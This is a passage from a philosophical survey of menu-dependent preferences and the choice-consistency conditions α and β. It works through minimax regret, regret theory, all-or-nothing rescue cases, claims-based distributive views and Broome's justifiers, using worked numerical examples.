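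The order of the options can change only if the value of having them depends on which one she takes. Sen's fasting man is fasting, rather than just going hungry, only if he could have eaten. The availability of a good meal therefore adds something to going without, but nothing to eating. We would have to write the value of having the options as v(x, S), which can differ from one option x to another. But then he values a particular use of his freedom, much as in the case of the reader's protest. The general claim that freedom is good therefore supports menu-dependent preferences less than it might seem to.

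### Minimax regret

Regret involves a more systematic comparison with the options one did not take. Suppose a farmer must decide what to plant with no idea how likely the year is to be dry or wet. If she follows maximin, a cautious rule, she chooses the crop whose worst result is best. This can be too cautious, since she would choose a crop that earns 1 in either kind of year over one that earns 0 in a dry year and 100 in a wet one.

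The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a different rule in 1951. The regret of an act f in a state s is the difference between what f yields in s and the most that any act on the menu S would have yielded there:

regret of f in s = max {g(s) : g ∈ S} − f(s)

Under minimax regret, the farmer finds the largest regret each act could bring and chooses an act for which it is smallest. In the last example, the steady crop could leave her 99 short of the best result and the risky one only 1 short, so she plants the risky one.

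Now suppose she can plant wheat, f, or barley, g, and then a merchant also offers her rice, h. In thousands of pounds, the crops would earn the following:

| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Largest regret without rice | Largest regret with rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat (f) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Barley (g) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rice (h) | 0 | 12 | | 8 |

Without rice, the best result is 8 in a dry year and 5 in a wet one. Wheat's regrets are 0 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, and barley's are 5 and 0, so she plants wheat. Rice raises the best result in a wet year to 12. The regrets are then 0 and 10 for wheat, 5 and 7 for barley, and 8 and 0 for rice, so she plants barley. She may choose barley from all three crops but not from wheat and barley alone, which violates α, even though she never plants rice.

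Rice adds 7 to the regret of both wheat and barley in a wet year. A wet year was already the worst case for wheat, so its largest regret rises by the full 7. Barley had no regret in a wet year, so its largest regret rises only from 5 to 7. The farmer has learned nothing about the weather, and if the merchant runs out of rice she will go back to wheat. Such cases are easy to construct, and *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a student exercise sheet, asks readers to make one up and tell a plausible story about it.

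An added act can change the order of the others in this way only if it does better than all of them in at least one state. Otherwise the best result in each state stays the same, and so do the regrets. Minimax regret therefore does not explain the attraction effect, where the added option is inferior.

The reversal also depends on looking only at the largest regret. Suppose the farmer thinks dry and wet years equally likely and minimises her average regret instead. Without rice, the averages are 1.5 for wheat and 2.5 for barley. With rice, they are 5 and 6. Rice adds 3.5 to both, so wheat's average regret is still lower by 1. The same happens with any probabilities, because the average of the best results is the same for every act on the menu. The act with the least average regret is therefore always the one with the highest average payoff.

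Minimax regret is a reason for menu-dependent preferences over acts, but not over worlds. An act under uncertainty can lead to different worlds, as planting wheat leads to one world if the year is dry and another if it is wet. If the farmer cares only about money, her ranking of those worlds never changes, since earning 8 is better than earning 5 whatever else she could have planted. If she knew that the year would be wet, the crop with the least regret would be the one that earned the most, and adding rice could not change how she ranks wheat and barley. The same arithmetic would apply to worlds only if the two columns stood for two things that matter in the same world, such as the interests of two people.

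### Regret theory and counterfactual utility

In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, published a different theory of regret that does use probabilities. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell suggested that money alone may not fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns that another choice would have been better may feel a loss, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling.

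In one version of Bell's theory, if someone receives y and would have received z from the other option, her utility is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)), with λ > 0

If y is larger than z, the last two terms together add at most 1 for rejoicing. If y is smaller, they subtract an amount for regret that grows faster and faster as the gap widens. Regret therefore does not cancel out here, although it did when the farmer averaged it.

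The theory can explain a well-known pattern from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second implies that it is less. Both choices make sense if people care about regret. In the first case, taking the gamble risks ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $3,000, while the safe option risks missing only an extra $1,000. In the second case, someone may end up with nothing whichever option she takes, and missing $4,000 hurts much more than missing $3,000.

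*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) treats regret as one kind of counterfactual utility, meaning utility that depends on both what happens and what would have happened under a different decision. A doctor might have another kind if she thinks it is worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let a patient die by keeping to the standard treatment.

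Such utilities can produce cycles. Suppose there are three lottery tickets, each equally likely to pay any of its three prizes:

a: 2, 4 or 9

b: 1, 6 or 8

c: 3, 5 or 7

The draws are independent, and each ticket pays 5 on average. Someone who cares only about doing better than the ticket she turned down will prefer a to b, because a pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. For the same reason, she will prefer b to c, and c to a. Whichever ticket she chooses from all three, there is another she would choose over it if only those two were available, so her choices violate α.

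In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) accepted this kind of result. For choices between two acts, his axioms resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility, but without transitivity. For larger menus, he explicitly let the preference between any two acts depend on which other acts are available.

Koch and colleagues avoid the cycle by changing what the person ranks. She ranks each decision together with what every available option would have paid, so taking a instead of b differs from taking a instead of c. Taking a instead of b, b instead of c, and c instead of a are all equally good, and each is better than taking the losing ticket from any of the pairs, so the ranking has no cycle. They prove more generally that expected counterfactual utility satisfies the four standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including transitivity, as long as the axioms apply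 to these richer objects.

They also restate an earlier result about choices between two options. For the person's preferences to be transitive over all lotteries, however the prizes are correlated, her utility must be the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the prize she receives. The other may depend on both prizes, but must be the same whichever she receives. Like the value of choosing from a list of cities, this second part cannot affect what she picks. So any regret that affects her choices between two options will make her preferences intransitive for some lotteries.

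A coherent ranking can still be foolish. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine someone who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Choosing the first gun scores 1 if he survives but would have died with the second. Choosing the second scores ½ if he survives but would have died with the first. All other outcomes score 0. If the two results are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/42 and the second 3/42, so he picks the first even though it is more likely to kill him. Koch and colleagues reply that the same scores could make sense for a judge who cares more about not imposing bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it than about preventing new crimes. That is plausible, but the axioms do not distinguish the judge from the roulette player, and Koch and colleagues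 leave it to the decision-maker to say what matters.

### Regret as a feeling and as a shortfall

A defender of the fixed ranking can say that regret is a feeling, and that feelings are part of what happens. A world in which the farmer earns £2,000 and is distressed by regret is worse than one in which she earns the same without that distress. If we count her distress among the outcomes, as Bell in effect did, a single ranking that favours more money and less distress is enough. The options affect how she would feel, but they give her no reason to rank the same experiences differently.

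This account fits regret theory well but minimax regret less well. The figures in the farmer's table are amounts of money, which don't depend on what she feels. If she planted the crop for a grandchild and knew that neither of them would find out what rice would have earned, barley would still be the minimax regret choice. One could also offer her a pill that prevents feelings of regret. If she would take it and plant wheat, she was only trying to avoid the feeling, but if she would still plant barley, she thinks the shortfall matters in itself.

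A further reply is that even the feeling of regret is a response to a reason that was already there. People usually regret a choice because they think they had reason to choose something else. If falling short of what one could have had were no reason for anything, regret would be a kind of mistake, and it would be sensible to get over it rather than plan around it.

If so, the farmer has to say what the reason is. Wheat earns 5 more than barley in a dry year and 3 less in a wet one, whether or not she can plant rice. She might say that she has no probabilities to work with and wants to be as close as possible to the best result whatever the weather. That aim makes sense, but it is an attitude to uncertainty, and she can hold it without thinking that the option of planting rice makes any of the worlds she might end up in better or worse. When she knows what each option will bring, choosing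 a worse one is a reason for regret, but a fixed ranking would already have ruled it out.

### Bargains within one person

Some rules do rank outcomes by comparing them with the rest of the menu even when nothing is uncertain. One comes from bargaining theory. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that two parties should settle on the agreement that gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, with that fraction as large as possible. If the menu is a short list, it may not contain an option that gives them equal fractions. A natural version of the rule then picks the option whose smaller fraction is largest.

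*Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* applies this idea to the conflicting sides of one person. Her introverted side would most like to stay at home alone, then to go for a walk with a friend, and would least like a dinner party. Her extroverted side has the opposite order. Suppose the evenings are worth the following to each side, where 0 is what each gets if they cannot agree:

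| Evening | Introvert | Extrovert |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 6 | 6 |
| Dinner party | 4 | 10 |
| Home | 10 | 0 |

If she can only go for a walk or to the party, the most the introvert can get is 6 and the most the extrovert can get is 10. The walk gives the introvert 100% of its maximum and the extrovert 60%, while the party gives them 67% and 100%. She goes to the party because the less satisfied side gets 67% there and only 60% on the walk. If she can also stay at home, the introvert's maximum rises to 10. The walk now gives both sides 60%, the party gives the introvert only 40%, and staying at home gives the extrovert nothing, so she goes for the walk. Her choices violate α, although she has learned nothing, broken no rule of manners, and knows exactly what each evening would be like.

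Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who reasons in a similar way about two people, by looking at how far each falls short of the most they could have got. If some settlements become unavailable and one person's maximum falls, he may choose a different settlement even though the old one is still possible. He is using the menu to judge how good each settlement is, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that it would be unnatural to describe him as obeying a norm that forbids certain settlements.

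Adding up the numbers would avoid the reversal. The party then scores 14, the walk 12 and staying at home 10, so the party beats the walk on either menu. But this assumes that a unit for the introvert is worth the same as a unit for the extrovert, and the bargaining rule is attractive partly because it does not need that assumption. Another way is to measure each side's share against the best evening it could ever have, much as one of Peitler and Schlag's rules does for the members of a group. Koch and colleagues discuss a similar method for lotteries, in which a person judges each one against a fixed list that may include some she cannot currently choose. Her choices then satisfy α and β, but her ranking of two lotteries can depend on what else is on the list. Similarly, whether she should go to the party tonight could depend on how much her introverted side would enjoy a month alone on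 an island she cannot reach.

It is also unclear why the two sides of one person should be owed equal shares. If the introverted side does badly tonight, the same woman still enjoys the party, and she may decide which side matters more to her. Two friends who have to spend the evening together cannot decide this as easily, because one of them would enjoy the party at the other's expense.

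## Moral choices in which a new option changes what is permitted

In a case from the philosopher Pete Graham, two people are drowning in a lake full of crocodiles. A man on the shore can dive in and save the first, but he will lose a leg. Most people think he is permitted to do this but not required to. If he could also save both people by losing the same leg, he would still be permitted to refuse, and he would be permitted to save both, but it seems wrong to lose the leg and save only one. The same two people are in danger in both versions, and adding the third option gives the man no new information about the first two options.

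Let 0, 1 and 2 stand for the number of people he saves. If we judge the remaining pairs in the same spirit, his permissible choices are:

C({0, 1}) = {0, 1}

C({0, 2}) = {0, 2}

C({1, 2}) = {2}

C({0, 1, 2}) = {0, 2}

These permissions violate property β, because 0 and 1 are both permissible on the first menu, but only 0 of the two remains permissible when 2 is added. They satisfy α and γ, like the choices of the traveller who could not compare Korea with Amsterdam or Brussels, so one set of pairwise comparisons generates all four lines: saving two beats saving one, and saving nobody ties with both.

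Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem", from 2017, has the same structure. A rescuer can save one or both of two children in a collapsing building, but he would lose his arms either way. Suppose he is willing to save one child but not both, because he dislikes the other. If he may save neither and it is wrong to save only one, it seems that he ought to save neither. Yet it would be strange if he ought to let a child die whom he is willing to save.

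Tina Rulli and Alex Worsnip have an example from business. A woman may open a factory with low standards or open none. If she could open one with high standards instead, it becomes wrong to open the low-standards factory, though she may still open none:

C({none, low}) = {none, low}

C({none, high}) = {none, high}

C({low, high}) = {high}

C({none, low, high}) = {none, high}

Again only β fails, but the explanation may be different. The man can save the second swimmer at no extra sacrifice, whereas high standards usually cost money, in which case the owner could cite the expense to defend the low-standards factory. Someone who still condemns it must think the expense justifies staying out of business but doesn't justify treating workers badly once she has hired them, perhaps because she owes her employees more than she owes strangers.

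A person's choices can violate α even when the permissions satisfy it. Suppose the owner opens the low-standards factory when the only alternative is to open none. When she could also open the high-standards one, she opens none, because she does not want to run that expensive factory and refuses to do wrong by opening the low-standards one. She acts permissibly both times. But she picks "none" from the larger menu and not from the smaller one, which violates α. If she prefers what she picks, her preference between "low" and "none" has reversed. It is still unsettled whether morality ever requires such a reversal or only allows it.

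### Cost as an excuse

On the simplest theory that lets people do less than the best, an act is permissible if it is good enough. This theory cannot explain the lake case, even if the threshold for being good enough depends on which options are available. If saving one person is better than saving nobody, then it meets any threshold that saving nobody meets. So either saving one becomes worse than saving nobody when the third option is added, or permissibility depends on something besides how good the options are.

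Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, defends the latter explanation. He distinguishes reasons, which favour an act and can require it, from prerogatives, which can justify an act without favouring it at all. The man on the shore has a prerogative to keep his leg. An act is permissible unless the reasons for some alternative outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for the act. Muñoz gives these illustrative weights for Horton's case:

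| | Save nobody | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Saving nobody has a total weight of 11 in its defence, which exceeds the weight of 10 in favour of saving two, so it is permissible. Saving one has only 5 in its defence, so it is wrong when saving two is possible. When saving two is not possible, the only alternative to saving one is saving nobody, which has a weight of 1 in its favour, so saving one is permissible. The weights don't depend on which options are available. Adding the option of saving two makes saving one wrong only because the reasons for saving two outweigh the defence of saving one.

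On this view, there is more reason to save one than to save nobody, whatever else is available. By "better" Muñoz means only "supported by more reason", but the top row could also represent the goodness of worlds without changing which acts are permitted. Either way, a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Muñoz thinks that many philosophers' assumption that this is impossible is plausible only if one pictures right and wrong as regions of a single scale.

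The strength of an excuse can also depend on the alternative. Frances Kamm imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and could instead save a life at great personal sacrifice. She may do nothing rather than make the sacrifice, and she may break the promise to save the life, but she may not break the promise just to do nothing. If she always had a large prerogative to do nothing, it would also excuse missing lunch. Muñoz's explanation is that the rescue would leave her much worse off than doing nothing would, and lunch would not, so she has the prerogative to choose doing nothing over the rescue but not over lunch. Her excuse depends on which two acts we compare but not on any third option, much as Handfield's "ertnog" depended on which two people we compared.

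A single scale works for the lake if each option has a range of values and is wrong when its whole range lies below another's. Muñoz points out that this fails if the agent can save nobody, save one, save two or keep a promise to meet someone for lunch. Saving two makes saving one wrong, so the range for saving one lies entirely below the range for saving two. Saving two does not make doing nothing wrong, so the top of the range for doing nothing must reach at least the bottom of the range for saving two. Keeping the promise does make doing nothing wrong, so its range lies entirely above the range for doing nothing. The range for keeping the promise would then lie entirely above the range for saving one, and it would be wrong to break a lunch date to save a life.

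Derek Parfit suggested a different fixed ranking, in which saving nobody is "on a par" with both rescues. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Saving one is then wrong because it is worse than saving two, and saving nobody is permissible because nothing is better than it. This ranking also gives the right permissions on every menu, but it implies that saving one is not better than saving nobody, all things considered, which Muñoz counts against it.

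### Whether saving nobody becomes preferable

On the rival reading, the third option changes how the other two compare. Horton's argument relied on the principle that if A is permissible and B is wrong, one ought to do A rather than B. This principle gives a menu-dependent preference when combined with a standard account of moral reasons, which *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation* (Portmore 2016) describes and then criticises. On that account, an agent has more moral reason to do one act than another if and only if he morally ought to prefer its outcome. When the man can save only one person, doing so is more than duty requires, so he ought to prefer the world in which he does it. If Horton's principle holds, and the man has more moral reason to do what is permissible than what is wrong, then once he can save two people he ought to prefer the world in which both drown to the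 world in which only one does.

That is hard to believe, and it is even harder to believe in a more extreme case from Pummer's (2019) *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. By pressing a button, a person would save a hundred children but die in agony on hot coals. Pressing a second button would do the same and also prevent another child from losing a foot. She is permitted to press neither, but it seems wrong to press the first, since a child would needlessly lose a foot. Horton's principle, extended to what one should do if one rules out the best option, implies that anyone who will not press the second button should let all hundred die.

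A bystander's preferences support the same conclusion. Suppose a woman on the far bank of the lake, who cannot help, sees the man dive in and save one swimmer, then learns that he could have saved both. She may be furious with him, but she has no reason to wish he had stayed on the shore. The news doesn't change her ranking of the three worlds or her reason to be glad that one person survived.

Pummer replaces Horton's principle with conditional permissions. If the man is not going to save both people, he may save one, which is the next best thing, or save nobody. This conditional permission does not make saving one permissible, because he can still save both. If he could save three people by losing the same leg, he should save three or none. If he is not going to save three, he should save two or none, and saving only one is still impermissible. So the advice follows the fixed order of the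 rescues without requiring any of them.

Horton's own solution is to deny that the rescuer may always save nobody. A rescuer who is willing to give up his arms to save one child cannot cite their loss as a reason not to save both. He therefore ought to save both, and if he is not going to, he ought to save one. For a willing rescuer, the permissible act on every menu is then the one that saves the most children, so β holds. An unwilling rescuer keeps the original permissions, so β still fails. Pummer raises two difficulties for this view. First, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others would do more than duty requires, because anyone who makes it was willing to. Second, someone torn between keeping his arms and saving the children, who is willing to make the sacrifice but does not make it, would act wrongly, while someone who was never willing would do nothing wrong.

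Christian Barry and Seth Lazar give the menu a larger role. As Muñoz reports their view, the chance to save two people creates a new moral reason against saving only one, because doing so would now mean letting someone die for nothing. That reason makes saving one morally worse than saving nobody. Muñoz grants that the idea has some merit but thinks it is not needed to explain the permissions. They satisfy α and γ, so unchanging comparisons between pairs are enough to produce them. He adds that the idea does not extend to Kamm's case. When keeping the promise becomes possible, doing nothing and saving the life both become ways of breaking it. The new reason therefore counts equally against each, yet only doing nothing becomes wrong. His first argument shows only that changing reasons are unnecessary here. The second is more damaging, because it means Barry and Lazar need a separate account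 of a case that looks very similar.

Pummer describes a variant in which the reasons do seem to change. Someone can sacrifice both arms to save a child's left arm. This makes the outcome worse from an impartial point of view, but many people think one may favour a stranger over oneself. Now suppose he could also sacrifice both arms to save the child's arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm is then arguably so disrespectful to the other child that it is morally worse than doing nothing, and he should keep his arms if he isn't going to save the life.

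Here adding an option makes a previously permissible preference impermissible, and not just because the new option is a better rescue. But this is weak evidence that the goodness of worlds has changed. Losing two arms to save one was already impartially worse than doing nothing on the smaller menu. He was free to depart from that impartial ranking to his own detriment, but he no longer is once the option is added, because doing so would then express contempt for someone else.

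### Claims that depend on what else could have been done

A stronger case for menu-dependence comes from theories that consider the people affected instead of the burden on the agent. On these theories, someone has a complaint about a world if she could have been better off, so the size of her complaint depends on which worlds were available. Suppose the columns of the farmer's table stand for two people, Ann and Beth, instead of two kinds of weather. If the aim is to make the largest individual shortfall as small as possible, a world with 8 for Ann and 2 for Beth is a better choice than one with 3 and 5, but adding a world with 0 and 12 reverses the order. This reversal violates α without involving uncertainty, because the options are worlds.

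In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, Otsuka (2017) argues that worse alternatives matter as well as better ones. Officials must build an airport either to the southwest or to the southeast of a city. People near the chosen site will suffer severely. People near the other site will suffer moderately, and so will villagers due south, who live between the two. If the officials choose the southwest, the southeasterners and the southerners end up equally badly off. But Otsuka thinks the southeasterners have a weaker complaint, because they were lucky to escape a much worse result.

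Many people will agree, but it is unclear how much this shows about which world to choose. The southerners suffer the same harm at either site, so their complaint, however strong, cannot favour one site over the other. The intuition might be about who deserves an apology or compensation afterwards, and a ranking that stays the same whatever options are available could allow for that.

Otsuka treats the goodness of worlds as independent of complaints. He holds that what one ought to choose depends both on complaints and on the "anonymous" goodness of a distribution, which ignores who in particular gets what. A complaint can be a reason to choose a distribution that is slightly worse in this sense. So on his view, what one ought to choose can depend on the menu even if anonymous goodness does not. He applies the idea mainly to people who might never exist, but it also affects choices in which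 the same people exist whatever happens.

Harney and Khawaja (2022), in *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets*, call Otsuka's proposal the Weakening View and propose a rival, the Combining View. On the Combining View, each person has a pairwise claim for or against a distribution relative to every alternative, equal to how much she would gain or lose. Adding these up gives her overall claim for or against that distribution, relative to the whole menu. There is then moral reason to satisfy the strongest overall claim that anyone has. In one of their cases, Ann and Beth would live for the following numbers of years:

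| Plan | Ann's years | Beth's years | Ann's overall claim | Beth's overall claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 50 | +40 | −15 |
| Y | 50 | 70 | −20 | +45 |
| Z | 50 | 45 | −20 | −30 |

With only X and Y available, Ann and Beth have equal and opposite claims. Adding Z breaks the tie in favour of X on the Weakening View and in favour of Y on the Combining View. On the Weakening View, Beth's complaint against X is weaker than Ann's complaint against Y, because Beth could have done worse than X, with only 45 years, while Y gives Ann her worst result. On the Combining View, Beth's claim to Y is the strongest, because Y gives her 20 years more than X and 25 more than Z.

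Harney and Khawaja admit that intuition does not settle this case, since one can feel either that Beth should be content with 50 years or that she deserves special attention because she has the most to lose. They object that Otsuka treats gains and losses unequally. On his view, a gain over a worse alternative can weaken a person's complaint but never gives her a claim of her own, and they see no reason for the difference. They also imagine a case in which Ann could have 70 years, 50 or 1, and nobody has a competing claim. It seems wrong that her complaint about getting 50 instead of 70 should almost disappear because she might have had 1. On the Combining View, her claim against losing those 20 years keeps its full strength, though the gain of 49 outweighs it in her overall claim about getting 50.

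### Choices that turn on an option nobody takes

The Combining View can do more than break ties. Suppose the plans are these:

| Plan | Ann's years | Beth's years | Ann's overall claim | Beth's overall claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 | +30 | −5 |
| Q | 50 | 65 | −30 | +40 |
| R | 60 | 40 | 0 | −35 |

If only P and Q are available, Ann's claim to P is 20 and Beth's claim to Q is 15, so P is the right choice. If R is also available, Ann's claim to P rises to 30 and Beth's claim to Q rises to 40, so Q is the right choice. R is worse than P for both women and nobody would choose it, yet Ann loses twenty years of life because it is available. Q is the right choice from all three plans but not from P and Q alone, which violates α.

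This instability is harder to defend than the one in the lake case. The man on the shore can explain why saving only one swimmer is no longer acceptable by pointing to the second, whom he could save with no extra sacrifice. Officials who chose Q would have to tell Ann that she would have had 70 years if a plan that was worse for everyone had not been available. Anyone who wanted Q could bring it about by proposing R. Muñoz quotes Peter Vallentyne and Bertil Tungodden, who ask why an option that wins against two others would not also win against one of them alone, and in this case it is hard to see a good answer.

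The fault lies in the rule that picks out the strongest single overall claim, just as minimax regret picked out the largest single regret. With three plans, a person's overall claim to a plan is three times what she gets from it, minus the sum of what she would get from all three. Ann's overall claims to P and Q therefore differ by three times 20, and Beth's by three times 15. Whatever the third plan is, Ann has more at stake between P and Q than Beth does, so the reversal comes only from the rule. Adding the two women's overall claims would score P at 25, Q at 10 and R at −35, which is the same order as the plans' total years of life. Harney and Khawaja allow combining their view with other ways of weighing different people's claims, including adding them up. But when everyone exists in every distribution, adding them up removes the menu-dependence.

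Complaints about shortfalls are easier to defend when the extra option offers someone a real benefit. In the example adapted from the farmer's table, Beth could have had 12, but only in a world that left Ann with nothing, so it is doubtful that Beth can complain about not getting it.

Otsuka addresses a similar worry by counting only genuine moral options, which exclude any that it would be manifestly unreasonable to consider. Nobody can weaken Beth's complaint about an early death by pointing out that they could have enslaved and tortured her instead. This excludes some distorting alternatives, but a small improvement in an option nobody will choose might make it a genuine option and so change the ranking of the others. Otsuka agrees that this would be implausible, and replies that a zone of indeterminacy separates genuine options from the rest, so no slight change can take an option all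 the way across. But if the option improves enough to cross the zone, the ranking of the others can still change, even if the option itself turns out to be impermissible.

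## Whether the menu is already part of the world

When officials drop plan P for plan Q because plan R has become possible, they seem to reverse their preference between two unchanged plans. A defender of the fixed ranking can reply that the plans have changed. "Ann lives 70 years and Beth lives 50" describes only an outcome. The complete world also includes the fact that the officials could have carried out R, so once R becomes possible, they are choosing between different worlds. Likewise, a world in which the polite guest takes an apple when one mango was left is different from a world in which she takes an apple when two mangoes were left. She can rank all such worlds in one fixed order.

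The strongest reply to the apparent cases of menu-dependence is that the menu is already part of the world, because this reply applies to all of them and needs only the definition of a world. Even an unused option usually makes some difference to a world's history. For example, the second mango is in the basket whether or not anyone eats it.

### Conditions that forbid nothing

Suppose that worlds include their menus, and consider one person choosing at one moment. If a world w is on her menu S, then w includes the fact that she could have brought about the worlds in S and no others, so w cannot be on any other menu. But α, β and γ only restrict how she may treat options that appear on more than one menu. No world does, so she satisfies all three conditions whatever she chooses. Sen accepted that one could describe options this way, but pointed out that conditions relating different menus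 would then be vacuous.

Once the menu is part of the option, a single ranking can generate any pattern of choices. Suppose a person has a choice function over pieces of fruit, however erratic, and let (x, S) stand for taking x from menu S. We can rank these pairs in two tiers, with (x, S) in the upper tier if she may take x from S and in the lower tier if she may not. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it generates all her choices. Stewart needed a separate ranking for each menu to get this result. The classical theorems about α, β and γ do not help to constrain her choices either, because they assume that we know what she would choose from every menu one can form, and nobody could face a menu made up of "an apple from the small basket" and "a mango from the large basket".

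If descriptions of the options leave out the menu, the conditions have content again, but they may also leave out something the person cares about, such as whether a mango was the last one. So defenders of α need a principle for deciding which facts about the menu belong in the description of an outcome.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses two cases that are useful for testing such principles. The easy case comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. The hard case is Herb, who wants only a good return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault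 shares and Renault shares to Volkswagen shares. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat.

Both men's preferences go round in a circle, like the preferences among the three lottery tickets, so either man would break α if he had to choose from all three of his options. Maurice can escape the circle by treating "home" as two outcomes:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

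Here ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". Herb can do the same with Fiat:

Fiat instead of Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat instead of Volkswagen

Maurice seems reasonable and Herb does not, so a good principle should allow Maurice, but not Herb, to split his outcome.

### Including whatever the chooser cares about

Sen distinguished culmination outcomes, which are only the end results, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the results came about, who did the choosing and what else was available. If the host puts the last mango on the guest's plate, the culmination outcome is the same as if the guest had taken it, but the comprehensive outcome is different. Maurice's cowardice and Herb's rejection of Volkswagen are both parts of comprehensive outcomes, and the distinction gives us no reason to ignore Herb's rejection. Sen wanted to show that people can still maximise when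 they care about the process of choice, not to rescue α.

Neumann (2007) proposed in *Choosing and Describing* that an option's description should include every feature relevant to the person's decision, but no norms. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium one when there is also a large slice. If we describe the slices only by their size, she violates α. The violation disappears if we also say which slice is the largest on the plate. Anyone could check this with a ruler, whereas calling a slice "the greedy choice" would put the norm into the description.

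This works for Maurice if we replace "with cowardice" with a neutral description, such as "having turned down a frightening trip". But Herb's description, "Fiat, with Volkswagen also on offer", is just as neutral, and he needs it to apply his rule. Neumann admits that the resulting notion of consistency is "less aggressive" than the usual one. It would still rule out choosing differently from two menus that are alike in every respect the person cares about, but Herb does not do that.

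Filipović discusses a related suggestion by Mamou that decision theory applies only once the description of the outcomes includes everything relevant to the agent. A separate theory then determines what counts as a good description. This stops people from defending their preferences by redescribing the outcomes afterwards, but Herb could have listed his four outcomes from the start. Filipović argues that any principle based only on the agent's own interests will be too permissive, because those interests determine both how he ranks the outcomes and which outcomes he counts as different. If an option seems to occupy two places in his ranking, he usually has some reason for this that he can use to split the option in two. Banning descriptions that merely mention the alternative wouldn't help either, because Herb could say that shares in Italian carmakers will do worse than shares in German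 ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and apply this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

### Broome's justifiers

Broome concluded that the limits must come from outside the agent's preferences. On his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and without one a rational person must be indifferent. If it is cowardly for Maurice to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, that makes staying at home worse, so he may treat it as a different outcome. But Fiat shares do not become a worse investment because Volkswagen shares are also for sale. So Herb is not allowed to split his outcome, and his preferences are intransitive.

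This gives the right answer in both cases, but it also guarantees that α has no rational exceptions. Suppose it is rational to prefer x to y on a large menu and y to x on a smaller one. If the change of menu made no justified difference to either option, Broome would require indifference between x on one menu and x on the other, and likewise for y. The person's preferences would then be

x on the large menu ≻ y on the large menu ~ y on the small menu ≻ x on the small menu ~ x on the large menu

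where ~ means indifference. This is a circle, so for the preferences to be rational, the change of menu must have made a justified difference to at least one of the options. By Broome's principle, that option is then a different outcome, and the person has not reversed a preference between the same two outcomes. Someone who believes in menu-dependent preferences could therefore agree with Broome about which choices are rational in every case and disagree only about how to describe them.

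It can also be hard to tell what counts as a justifier. Filipović imagines that Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home for a different reason, which is that if he stayed, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. If this feeling is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred is not, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a rejected alternative. If it is not a justifier, Maurice might ask why he should be rational, since being rational would mean giving up the option he values more.

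As with regret, Herb's feeling about owning Fiat shares is part of what happens, so if owning them would really make him miserable, he has a reason not to buy them. But then he cares about more than the return on his money. If he insists that he cares only about the return, his hatred gives him no reason to prefer Volkswagen. To apply Broome's principle, we therefore have to judge what is worth caring about as well as whether someone's preferences fit together.

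### Preferences that no choice could reveal

For Maurice's new ranking to be transitive, he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. Broome pointed out that Maurice could never act on this preference, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is an option. Letting him choose between menus would not help. Suppose one menu offered home and Rome, and the other offered only mountaineering. If he chose the first menu and then stayed at home, he would still have turned down mountaineering.

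If people may split outcomes freely, transitivity rules out none of the preferences they could reveal by choosing. It only requires them to have other preferences that they could never act on. Broome thought this was a serious problem for anyone who believes, following David Hume, that rationality requires only consistency among preferences. They would have to accept that rationality doesn't constrain preferences between things people can choose between.

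James Dreier replied that we can discover these other preferences by using our imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even after he has split the outcome. So transitivity does rule something out, and someone who had not noticed that his preferences formed a cycle might fail the test. But as Filipović points out, Herb could pass it. He prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" to Renault, and Renault to Volkswagen, so he could easily prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen too. That would make his preferences consistent but no more sensible.

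### Keeping the menu in a norm

Bossert and Suzumura's method includes the menu in the norm rather than in the options. It can describe Maurice as ranking home above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, with a norm that forbids staying at home whenever he could go mountaineering. It can likewise describe Herb as ranking Fiat above Renault and Renault above Volkswagen, with a norm that forbids buying Fiat whenever he could buy Volkswagen. The method explains both men's choices equally well, so it does not distinguish between them.

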